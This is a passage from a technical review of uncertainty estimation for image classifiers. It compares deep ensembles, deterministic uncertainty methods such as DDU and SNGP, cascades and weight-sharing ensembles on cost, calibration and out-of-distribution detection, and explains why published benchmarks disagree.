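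On the real datasets, density rejection barely helps. It rejected 29% of the heart images, yet coverage rose only from 0.731 to 0.752, so the network's ranges contained the true volume for about 68% of the rejected images and 75% of those it kept. The rejected images looked unusual but were only slightly harder to predict. Postels and colleagues found a similar weakness in classifiers. The synthetic tests may be easier because they mix familiar images with clearly new ones, while in a real shift every image may come from a different hospital or country. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images need a better model of the features than a few Gaussians. Adding spectral normalisation did not significantly improve the results.

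Without rejecting any images, the ensemble does better than density rejection on three of the six real datasets and ties on skin lesions. Coverage on some of these datasets varies by more than 0.05 between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Rejecting the images on which the ensemble's members disagreed lowered its coverage on the satellite, heart and skin images. This is probably because an ensemble already widens its predicted range when its members disagree, so many of the rejected images had wide ranges that contained the true value.

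An ensemble that rejected images by feature density combined the two approaches. It had the best average coverage of all the methods with rejection, but made predictions for the fewest images. Its coverage was still only 0.80 on the heart images and 0.55 on the tissue slides. A much simpler method, one network with a range of the same width for every image, had the best coverage on the tissue slides, at 0.84. This was also below the 90% that the method usually guarantees, because the guarantee assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the validation images.

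## Comparisons at equal computing cost

Most of the comparisons so far compare one network with an ensemble of three to ten. They show how much the extra computation helps, but not whether an ensemble is the best use of it. The same amount of computation could train and run one much larger network, or a DUM with some computation left over.

### What the methods cost

Postels and colleagues timed their methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 and one V100 graphics card. They reported no times for the ensemble, so the bottom row shows the softmax times multiplied by ten, assuming its ten members run one after another.

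| Method | Training (ms per image) | Prediction (ms per image) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |
| Ten softmax members (calculated) | 11.4 | 3.6 |

SNGP and DDU need little computing time to run, but they take about twice as long to train as an ordinary network. Spectral normalisation, which adds work to every training step, probably accounts for most of this. MIR, which does not use it, takes only 18% longer to train than an ordinary network. Because training one SNGP model takes about as long as training two ordinary networks, a ten-member ensemble needs less than five times as much computing time as SNGP to train, though about eight times as much to run.

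In the 2020 timings by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble of ten networks took 9.7 times as long as one network, so multiplying one network's time by the number of members is about right. Their SNGP took 1.6 times as long as an ordinary network, compared with 1.2 times in the results of Postels and colleagues. Liu and colleagues averaged over ten random draws of the logits, while Postels and colleagues used the faster mean-field formula and list a much smaller Gaussian process layer, with 10 dimensions instead of 1,024.

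Running ensemble members in parallel shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't reduce the total computation. Ten graphics cards could run ten members at once and return an answer in little more than 0.36 ms. That would help a self-driving car, but it requires buying and powering ten cards. On a single card, members can run at the same time only if one network leaves part of the card idle.

Besides computation, ensembles need extra memory because each member has its own copy of the weights, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or 0.1 gigabytes at four bytes each, so ten copies need 1 gigabyte. That is little for a data centre but can be too much for a small device. Dropout needs only one set of weights, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025)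 notes, but it still needs many passes through the network.

DUMs don't always save memory. On ImageNet, DDU's thousand covariance matrices for a ResNet-50 contain 4.2 billion numbers and take up about 17 gigabytes, far more than ten copies of the network would.

### Two members instead of ten

For the Brier score, one can calculate how much of an ensemble's advantage survives when it shrinks. Suppose that the members are independent training runs, and let V be the variance of their predicted probabilities, summed over the classes and averaged over the test inputs. The expected Brier score of an ensemble with M members is then

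B_M = B_1 − V · (1 − 1/M)

An ensemble of two members achieves 50% of the largest possible improvement, while five members achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. Two members therefore provide 56% of the benefit of ten with a fifth of the computation.

No such rule holds for AUROC, but it gives a rough estimate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Postels and colleagues measured an error-detection AUROC of 0.782 for the softmax baseline, 0.833 for SNGP and 0.850 for the ensemble. If a two-member ensemble kept 56% of the full ensemble's gain over the baseline, it would score about 0.82, slightly below SNGP. The ensemble's lead over SNGP could therefore disappear when both use the same training compute. The ensemble would still lead DDU's density, which did worse in that test than a single ordinary network, even though the single network needs less compute than either method.

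### One larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can provide the same uncertainty estimates and robustness as an ensemble. They accept that an ensemble outperforms its own members, but ask whether it has any advantage over a single network that performs equally well.

They start with the usual explanation for why ensembles work, which is that members disagree more on unfamiliar data. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k², which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble it splits into two parts:

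U(p̄) = (1/M) · Σ_m U(p_m) + Var

The first part is the members' average uncertainty. Var, the variance of the members' probabilities summed over the classes, measures their disagreement, much as mutual information does.

Abe and colleagues trained five-member ensembles with ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They tested the ensembles on the usual test images and on shifted ones, which were newly collected, taken from another source or artificially corrupted. Members disagreed more on the shifted images, but each member was also less certain about them. Among images with the same average uncertainty across members, disagreement was nearly the same whether or not the images were shifted. A Gaussian process on toy data, by contrast, had more variance away from the training data even at the same noise level, which is the behaviour distance-aware methods aim for.

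This result weakens the case for treating disagreement as a separate signal of unfamiliarity. It fits the later finding by Mucsányi and colleagues that mutual information and expected entropy rank ImageNet images in much the same order. However, all the shifted images showed familiar classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about detecting unknown classes.

Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as expected between two ensembles of equal quality. Making the network larger and adding members therefore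 helped with mostly the same images.

The third piece of evidence concerns robustness to shifted images. Networks that are more accurate on familiar images are usually more accurate on shifted ones, and the relationship is close to a straight line. A model is *effectively robust* if it does better on shifted images than this line predicts. Abe and colleagues plotted 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks and found that ensembles fell along the same lines. The pattern was the same for NLL and the Brier score. ECE on familiar images hardly predicted ECE on shifted ones, so for calibration they used a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Ensembles had no special advantage on that measure either. On this evidence, ensembles do better on shifted images because they already do better on familiar ones.

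The argument has an important gap because Abe and colleagues matched the models by performance, not computation. Making every layer k times as wide multiplies the computation by about k², so a network only twice as wide needs about as much computation as a four-member ensemble. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested a network twice as wide on CIFAR-10 and found no improvement at medium or high levels of corruption. Abe and colleagues concede that training one network to match an ensemble can be hard, and they say the choice depends on the user's computing budget.

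### Using the second member only when it matters

Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared ensembles with larger single networks at different levels of computation. They trained five sizes each of two efficient network designs, EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, on ImageNet, and built a two-member ensemble at every size. At selective prediction, ensembles were slightly worse than single networks that used the same amount of computation when that amount was small, and could be better when it was large.

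Ensembles had a clearer advantage in detecting images of unknown classes (OOD detection). Adding a second member reliably improved detection, while using a larger network sometimes did not, as with EfficientNet on a set of plant photographs. The conclusion of Abe and colleagues about shifted images therefore may not extend to unknown classes.

Xia and Bouganis also found a way to avoid most of the second member's computation. Suppose that a system rejects the most uncertain 20% of images. If the first member's uncertainty about an image is far from the rejection threshold, the second member's prediction will almost surely not change whether the system accepts the image. Their *cascade* therefore runs the first member on every image and the second only on those within ten percentiles of the threshold on either side. That is a fifth of the images, so the cascade runs an average of 1 + 0.2 =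 1.2 networks per image.

The savings were measured with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The table gives coverage at an error rate of 5%, including for a Packed-Ensemble, a kind of ensemble described below that needs less computation than a standard one.

| Model | Coverage (%) | Operations per image (billions) | Images per second (graphics card) | Time per image on a processor (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
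| Single network | 54.2 | 4.09 | 826 | 39.7 |
| Ensemble (2) | 57.5 | 8.18 | 439 | 84.2 |
| Cascade (2) | 57.0 | 4.91 | 687 | 50.6 |
| Packed-Ensemble (4) | 53.7 | 9.29 | 335 | 67.6 |

The cascade keeps 85% of the ensemble's gain in coverage and uses only 20% more operations than a single network. On a processor that handles one image at a time, it takes 27% longer than a single network. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks had about the same coverage as one EfficientNet-B4 and used less than 30% as many operations.

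These savings apply only near the chosen threshold, so a user who changes it has to reset the cascade. The user still has to train and store both networks. A system with a strict deadline also has to allow time to run both, because the 1.2 figure is an average. If many OOD images fall near the threshold, the second member runs more often. Xia and Bouganis corrected for this by setting the window from the mixture of images the system actually receives, which requires no labels.

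### Ensembles that share weights

Another way to save is to build several members into one network. *BatchEnsemble* gives all its members the same weight matrix W and lets each one rescale the rows and columns:

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

The vectors r_i and s_i belong to member i, and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so four separate members would need four million, but BatchEnsemble needs only 1,008,000. BatchEnsemble reduces computing time less than it reduces memory use. A graphics card can process the members together as one batch, but *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* notes that such methods still need the equivalent of several forward passes.

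Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested whether BatchEnsemble's members behave like a real ensemble. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. The first three columns of results are for CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption level.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Mutual information | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
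| Single network | 0.558 | 0.323 | – | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.547 | 0.308 | 0.008 | 0.888 |
| Dropout | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.575 | 0.206 | 0.176 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble closes only about an eighth of the gap in ECE between the single network and the deep ensemble, and its confidence interval overlaps with the single network's. Dropout closes about three-fifths. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagree, even on badly damaged images. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, they had almost the same weights and made almost the same predictions. (Even the deep ensemble is poorly calibrated here, with an average gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.)

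The inventors of BatchEnsemble had reported better results, but they used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the reported gain came from network size. They did not repeat the original experiments, so BatchEnsemble might still do better at that scale.

*Packed-Ensembles* keep their members more separate by dividing the channels of one network into groups that don't exchange information, so each group acts as a small network. *MIMO*, short for multiple-input multiple-output, trains one network to classify several images at once, then gives it several copies of the same image at test time. *Torch-Uncertainty* compared both with a deep ensemble of three vision transformers on ImageNet. Coverage is again measured at a 5% error rate.

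| Model | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 64.15 | 0.780 | 0.908 |
| Packed-Ensemble | 79.23 | 62.01 | 0.764 | 0.898 |
| MIMO | 80.59 | 65.67 | 0.781 | 0.891 |
| Deep ensemble (3) | 82.19 | 67.58 | 0.788 | 0.921 |

The Packed-Ensemble is worse than a single network in every column, and MIMO is clearly better only in coverage. Packed-Ensembles also did not beat a single network's coverage in the ResNet-50 test by Xia and Bouganis, although that version used more operations than two full networks. Xia and Bouganis suggest that a ResNet-50 has little spare capacity on ImageNet to divide among members, which could also explain the transformer results.

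A Packed-Ensemble with a quarter of the weights of a four-member deep ensemble was slightly better than a single network at labelling the pixels of synthetic driving scenes from MUAD. Its mIoU was 71.9%, compared with 71.6% for the single network and 74.9% for the deep ensemble. Its AUROC for OOD detection was 0.826, about halfway between the single network's 0.813 and the deep ensemble's 0.840. BatchEnsemble detected OOD pixels about as well as the deep ensemble, but its mIoU was only 64.9%. The single network was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.5%, compared with 1.9% for the Packed-Ensemble and 1.6% for the deep ensemble. The researchers attribute the ensembles' poorer calibration to the image alterations used in training.

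Some methods speed up training instead. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) does this by adding noise to a network's weights. The resulting ensemble was about as robust to corrupted CIFAR-10 images as a standard ensemble but clearly less well calibrated.

### Adding a much smaller network

The members of an ensemble don't have to be the same size. In *Asymmetric Duos*, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) paired a large pretrained network with a small one, which they call a sidekick. In one example, the large network is a ConvNeXt-Base that needs 15 billion operations per image. Its sidekick needs 1.6 billion, which adds about 11% to the computation.

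A plain average would give the weaker network too much influence, so the duo uses a weighted sum of the logits:

f = T_large · f_large + T_small · f_small

The two weights minimise NLL on held-out images. If the sidekick is useless, its weight can fall to zero.

Across five image test sets, duos that used 10% to 20% more computation than the large network alone improved on its accuracy, error detection and selective prediction. To test whether higher accuracy explained the other gains, Zhou and colleagues kept the large network's answers and took only the uncertainty from the duo. Error detection still improved by about as much. Calibration barely changed, because temperature scaling had already calibrated the large networks well.

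This approach also avoids the lack of diversity in ensembles that share pretrained weights, because a sidekick has a different design and its own pretraining. The improvements suggest that adding even a much weaker network can be worthwhile, though the experiments did not test whether making the large network 10% to 20% larger would have helped as much.

### Deterministic methods at matched cost

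None of these studies of computing cost measured a DUM that uses distance or feature density. Xia and Bouganis mention SNGP and DDU only as related work, and the *Torch-Uncertainty* library does not include SNGP. Packed-Ensembles and MIMO need only one pass through one network, but they compute their estimates from several predictions. The closest to a matched comparison is the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which shallow ensembles ranked above SNGP at error detection and below it on ECE.

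The timings suggest that SNGP could easily and fairly be compared with a cascade of two ordinary networks. The two networks would take 2.28 ms per image to train and the cascade about 0.43 ms per image to run, compared with 2.47 ms and 0.44 ms for SNGP. The cascade would probably do well at selective prediction, which Xia and Bouganis designed it for. SNGP might well have better calibration, because the cascade uses a single network's probabilities for four-fifths of the images. A fair test would apply temperature scaling to those probabilities, which adds almost no computation. SNGP models could also form a cascade, since Xia and Bouganis point out that single-pass methods can serve as members of one.

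## Why the studies disagree

Three of the studies tested whether a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can distinguish photographs of house numbers (SVHN) from CIFAR-10 test images, and their results conflict. The table gives their AUROCs for OOD detection. The DDU paper appears twice because it reports results for two types of network.

| Study | Who ran it | Network | Ensemble size | Runs | Ensemble's score | DUM AUROC | Ensemble AUROC |
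|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | DDU's inventors | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 5 | 25 | Predictive entropy | DDU 0.979, SNGP 0.940 | 0.977 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | DDU's inventors | ResNet-50 | 5 | 25 | Predictive entropy | DDU 0.948, SNGP 0.932 | 0.948 |
| *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* | SNGP's inventors | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 10 | 10 | Highest probability | SNGP 0.960 | 0.947 |
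| Postels and colleagues | Independent team | ResNet-50 or ResNet-18 | 10 | 5 | Mutual information | DDU 0.663, SNGP 0.925 | 0.937 |

DDU matches the deep ensemble in its inventors' tests but falls far behind it in the independent test. SNGP beats an ensemble of ten networks in its inventors' test, but loses by 0.037 to an ensemble of five when DDU's inventors run both on the same type of network.

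DDU's results also depend more on who tested it than the ensemble's or SNGP's do. Its AUROC varies by 0.316 across the table, compared with 0.040 for the ensemble and 0.035 for SNGP.

### Reimplementation and training

The evidence that implementation matters is strongest for DDU. Mukhoti and colleagues also scored their ResNet-50 ensemble by mutual information and got 0.941, almost the same as the 0.937 Postels and colleagues got with that score. Postels and colleagues' classifiers were much less accurate, but this barely affected the ensemble on this test. Weak classifiers alone are therefore a poor explanation for DDU's fall from 0.948 to 0.663.

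The two teams trained DDU differently. Postels and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, added dropout and reduced the features to 100 dimensions, whereas a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048. DDU's inventors used gradient descent with momentum and modified the network's shortcuts and activation function to keep it sensitive to its input. Postels and colleagues mention neither modification in their training details. Their loose spectral bound of 7 is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because removing spectral normalisation worsened DDU's result on this test by only 0.018 in its inventors' ablation.

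Two other density methods, MIR (0.916) and DCU (0.992), did well in the independent team's software. Density scoring therefore worked there in general, and the problem probably lies in DDU's features or in how the team fitted the Gaussians to them. Mukhoti and colleagues point to a similar result from 2020, when Postels and a different set of co-authors reported an AUROC of only 0.74 for feature density on this pair of datasets.

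The best results in the table for SNGP and DDU both come from tests by their inventors. Inventors know which settings matter, so they may get better results even if they treat rival methods fairly. An inventor's figure shows how well a method can work when an expert uses it, while an independent figure also reflects how easy the method is to get wrong.

### The score read from an ensemble

The studies may disagree about SNGP mostly because their ensembles performed differently. A single ordinary Wide ResNet had nearly the same AUROC in the SNGP and DDU experiments (0.946 and 0.944). Ensembling raised it by only 0.001 in the SNGP experiments but by 0.033 in the DDU experiments, even though the SNGP team's ensemble had twice as many members. With a gain of 0.033, the SNGP team's ensemble would have beaten SNGP.

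One difference between the two ensembles is the uncertainty score. The SNGP paper used the highest averaged probability, and the DDU paper used predictive entropy. These can rank images differently. Suppose an ensemble gives one image probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes, and another image 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of nine others. The first image is more uncertain by highest probability (0.5 against 0.55), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.68 against 0.69). If the members' guesses about a house number scatter over many classes, entropy will reflect this better than the highest probability will. This explanation fits the figures, but it is untested because neither paper reported both scores for its ensemble.

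The results can also depend on whether the ensemble's uncertainty is measured by predictive entropy or mutual information. With ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on Tiny-ImageNet, the ensemble scored 0.777 with predictive entropy and 0.816 with mutual information. DDU scored 0.821, so its lead is either 0.044 or 0.005, depending on the measure used for the ensemble. With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the ensemble scored 0.025 higher with predictive entropy than with mutual information.

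Mukhoti and colleagues explain that predictive entropy often performs best because standard datasets contain few ambiguous images, which it can fail to separate from unfamiliar ones. Of the ten papers on out-of-distribution detection that Mukhoti and colleagues listed, only two had tried mutual information with ensembles, so an ensemble scored by mutual information is not quite the baseline that most of the literature used.

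The choice of score does not fully explain the disagreement. Something else must have lowered the result for Postels and colleagues' ensemble, which scored only 0.758 on the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 ensemble reached 0.898 with mutual information, and dropout reached 0.820 with mutual information in Postels and colleagues' own test.

DUMs allow some choice of uncertainty score, but ensembles allow more. The 2022 SNGP paper reports an AUROC of 0.984 on house numbers with the Dempster–Shafer measure, up from 0.960 and slightly above DDU's best. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg note that one can apply any measure of disagreement to any set of explicit predictions, such as an ensemble's, while a single-pass method usually offers only its built-in score.

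### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

Some of the disagreement is only about what "calibration" means. Postels and colleagues use the word to mean error detection, and in their summary of the methods they mark SNGP as well calibrated and DDU as poorly calibrated. Mukhoti and colleagues report a lower ECE for DDU than for SNGP on CIFAR-10, and both findings can be right because they measure different things.

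There is also a real conflict over expected calibration error (ECE). The figures for undamaged images come from the papers that introduced DDU and SNGP, both of which used a Wide ResNet-28-10. Mukhoti and colleagues applied temperature scaling before measuring ECE. The SNGP team tuned SNGP's kernel amplitude on held-out data but reported no comparable tuning for the other two methods.

| Dataset | Method | ECE in the SNGP paper | ECE in the DDU paper |
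|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary network | 0.107 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 0.041 | 0.033 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling takes the ordinary network from clearly worse than SNGP to clearly better. On CIFAR-100, SNGP's lead over the ordinary network shrinks from 0.077 to 0.003, and SNGP falls behind the ensemble. Temperature scaling may not account for all of these changes, because the ensembles differ in size and the teams trained their networks separately. But the results in the table make it hard to credit SNGP's good ECE on clean images mainly to distance awareness.

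An ensemble's calibration also depends on whether temperature scaling is applied before or after averaging, as Rahaman and Thiery (2021) discuss in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. Averaging makes predictions less confident, which helps when the members are overconfident but makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already calibrated. They found that ensembling could even worsen calibration when the members had trained with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of images and reduces overconfidence. They recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result, which could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble when there was little training data.

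The underconfidence follows from a simple inequality. For any input, the highest averaged probability can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities:

max_k p̄_k ≤ (1/M) · Σ_m max_k p_m,k

An ensemble's confidence on an input is at most the mean confidence of its members, and the two are equal only if some class is the top choice of every member. If the members are calibrated, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy, so the ensemble's mean confidence is at most that accuracy. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is then at least its gain over their mean accuracy.

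The DDU experiments allow a rough check. The fourth column below shows the gain in accuracy, which is also the smallest ECE that an average of perfectly calibrated members could have.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy of one network (%) | Accuracy of ensemble (%) | Smallest possible ECE | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.98 | 96.59 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.04 | 96.06 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
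| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95.08 | 96.18 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.26 | 82.79 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.91 | 81.06 | 0.032 | 0.035 |

The reported ECE is slightly above the minimum in all five cases, as expected if the team scaled each member before averaging. This evidence is circumstantial, since an ensemble could have the same ECE for other reasons. But if the team did scale first, DDU's better calibration with ResNet-50 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 comes from the order of scaling and averaging, and fitting a single temperature after averaging might remove DDU's advantage.

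### Test images that are not really unfamiliar

STL10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, is the clearest case of a bad OOD test. If a detector gave every image of the one new class, monkeys, a higher score than any CIFAR-10 image but scored the other nine classes just like CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. In the independent test, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.875 and the DUMs' were between 0.633 and 0.752, so all of them reacted to something other than unknown classes, and the ensemble reacted most. The ensemble's largest win in that study should therefore count for very little as evidence about unknown objects.

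Tiny-ImageNet has a milder form of the same defect, since it includes several breeds of dog and cat, which are both CIFAR-10 classes. CIFAR-100 overlaps less with CIFAR-10, though its pickup trucks arguably belong to the truck class. Even if a detector scored all of them as in-distribution, its AUROC would fall by only about 0.005, but that is as large as some of the gaps between DDU and ensembles.

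Image preparation can also affect results. The SNGP team normalised unfamiliar images with the brightness and contrast statistics of the training set. Normalising each dataset with its own statistics would remove a difference that the detector could otherwise use. The shift in DDU's ImageNet-O scores between the two versions of its paper suggests that such details can affect results more than the choice of method does.

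### How much a single run can mislead

Training is random, so two runs of the same method give different results. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single run can differ from the average of many. They trained small networks on six regression datasets, with between 10 and 2,000 examples, and repeated every setting 50 times. They scored the results with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a predicted distribution with the true value.

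On three of the datasets, the least reliable results came from networks that predict a mean and a variance, and from ensembles of five such networks. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with 100 training examples, a single network's result typically missed the 50-run average by 94%, and an ensemble's by 91%. Only 6% of the single-network runs and 16% of the ensemble runs came within 10% of the average, so ensembling did little to make a one-run benchmark reliable. Dropout gave much more consistent results, with a typical error of at most 17% on this dataset. The largest typical error, about 560%, came from an approximate Bayesian method on protein data, where a few runs diverged.

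More data did not always reduce the spread between runs at first; on a robot-arm dataset, the spread peaked at 500 examples. Zhan and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training loss, which corrects the predicted mean μ in proportion to (y − μ)/σ². When a network predicts a large variance σ² for a badly fitted example, this correction becomes weaker. With a modified loss that reduces this effect, the spread shrank much more smoothly as data increased.

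These results don't transfer directly to the image benchmarks. The study included no DUM, and each repetition drew a new training set as well as a new random start, which adds variation that a fixed benchmark lacks. By 1,000 examples, the standard deviation between runs had fallen to about 0.01 or less on every dataset. The researchers found no such peaks in four classification tasks measured by Brier score. Their finding that variance between runs predicts single-run error is nearly true by definition, because they measured that error as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

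Small gaps between methods in the image studies could also be due to chance variation between runs. In the independent test on house numbers, SNGP trailed the ensemble by 0.012, with standard deviations of about 0.020 and 0.009. If results are roughly normally distributed, SNGP would score higher about 29% of the time if each method were run once. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, each method needs about twenty runs for a gap of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP led the ensemble by 0.054 on house numbers, but its standard deviation was 0.112 over five runs, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

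The larger conflicts are too big to be due to chance, so a systematic difference between the experiments must have produced them. DDU's deficit of 0.274 is about eight times its standard error, even though its results varied a lot. SNGP's lead of 0.013 in its inventors' test is about nine times its standard error over ten seeds.

The published error margins may also not be comparable. For the accuracy of an ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the SNGP paper reports ±0.19 percentage points and the DDU paper ±0.02. The first is probably the spread between runs, and the second the standard error of a 25-run average, which is one-fifth of the spread between those runs. Treating them as the same measure would make the networks in the DDU paper seem far more stable than those in the SNGP paper.

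### Near-OOD and far-OOD across the studies

The table gives the DUM's AUROC minus the ensemble's, to check whether ensembles do better on near-OOD images and DUMs on far-OOD ones. A positive number means the DUM did better. House numbers are the far-OOD set, and the other CIFAR dataset is the near-OOD set. The figures from Mukhoti and colleagues are for the Wide ResNet, with the ensemble scored by predictive entropy.

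| Study | DUM | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 SNGP paper | SNGP | +0.013 | −0.012 | +0.034 | −0.016 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | SNGP | −0.037 | −0.010 | +0.062 | – |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | DDU | +0.001 | −0.008 | +0.080 | – |
| Postels and colleagues | SNGP | −0.012 | +0.103 | +0.054 | −0.070 |
| Postels and colleagues | DDU | −0.274 | −0.120 | +0.068 | +0.008 |

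The near-OOD half of the summary is fairly well supported. The ensemble leads in six of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. DDU leads in one by 0.008, which is within its variation between runs. SNGP leads in the other by 0.103, but only because the ensemble scored a strangely low 0.758. Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.898 for an ensemble, which is higher than SNGP's 0.861.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported an exception that is harder to dismiss. SNGP outperformed the deep ensemble on both near-OOD tests when they scored every model by the Dempster–Shafer measure. The ensemble's lead may therefore hold only for scores based on probabilities.

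The far-OOD results depend on the training data. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, the DUM wins all five comparisons. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, it wins one clearly, ties one and loses three. In a further test on CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues' own DUM, DUE, trailed an ensemble of five by 0.009 on house numbers. These studies mostly support the conclusion that DUMs detect house numbers better when the classifier has a hundred classes, not that they are better at far-OOD detection in general. Even that advantage may partly reflect how the ensembles were scored, since an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100 also beat a ten-member ensemble once the SNGP team used the Dempster–Shafer measure.

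### What a survey's ratings can settle

Gillis and Trappenberg rate the methods in their July 2026 survey on OOD detection and calibration, from close to the softmax baseline to top tier. They call deep ensembles the gold standard, but also place DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection with little computation. The ratings are qualitative judgements based on published results, not new experiments.

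DUQ's rating is hard to reconcile with the results above. In the Wide ResNet experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, DUQ scored below the softmax baseline on all three OOD sets for CIFAR-10, including CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.859 against the baseline's 0.894. In the independent test, it scored 0.843 on house numbers, compared with the ensemble's 0.937. DDU's rating is closer to its inventors' results than to the independent ones. Someone about to implement a method most needs to know whether its results vary between laboratories, and a single grade can't show that it scored 0.979 in one and 0.663 in another.

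According to the survey, the strongest uncertainty estimates also consistently come from methods that train several full networks and reach different solutions. This is compatible with top ratings for some DUMs in OOD detection if "uncertainty" also covers calibration and error detection. The ratings are useful for choosing which methods to test, but too coarse for choosing between a DUM and an ensemble for a particular task.

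### Checks for a fair comparison

A new comparison could avoid most of these problems with the following checks:

1. Reproduce each DUM's published result on its original network before changing anything. If DDU scores 0.66 on house numbers where its inventors got 0.98, find out why before testing it on anything else.
2. Choose the uncertainty scores in advance for each task, and report at least predictive entropy and mutual information for the ensemble. Where a DUM uses the Dempster–Shafer measure, give the ensemble a score based on its logits too.
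3. Tune every method on the same held-out data. For an ensemble, fit the temperature after averaging.
4. Report accuracy, ECE and a proper scoring rule, and call the ranking of errors "error detection".
5. Remove familiar classes from the OOD sets, prepare all images in the same way, and use several near-OOD and far-OOD sets instead of relying on house numbers.
6. Repeat the training until the standard error is well below the gap in question, and state whether the published margins are standard deviations or standard errors.
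7. Include an ensemble that costs about as much as the DUM, and one whose members have the same spectral normalisation.

None of the three studies in the first table passes all seven checks. The DDU experiments come closest on scores and number of runs, but the people who ran them had invented one of the methods. The independent team had no stake in DDU or SNGP, but some of its members helped devise MIR, another method in its comparison. Its DDU result also fails the first check.
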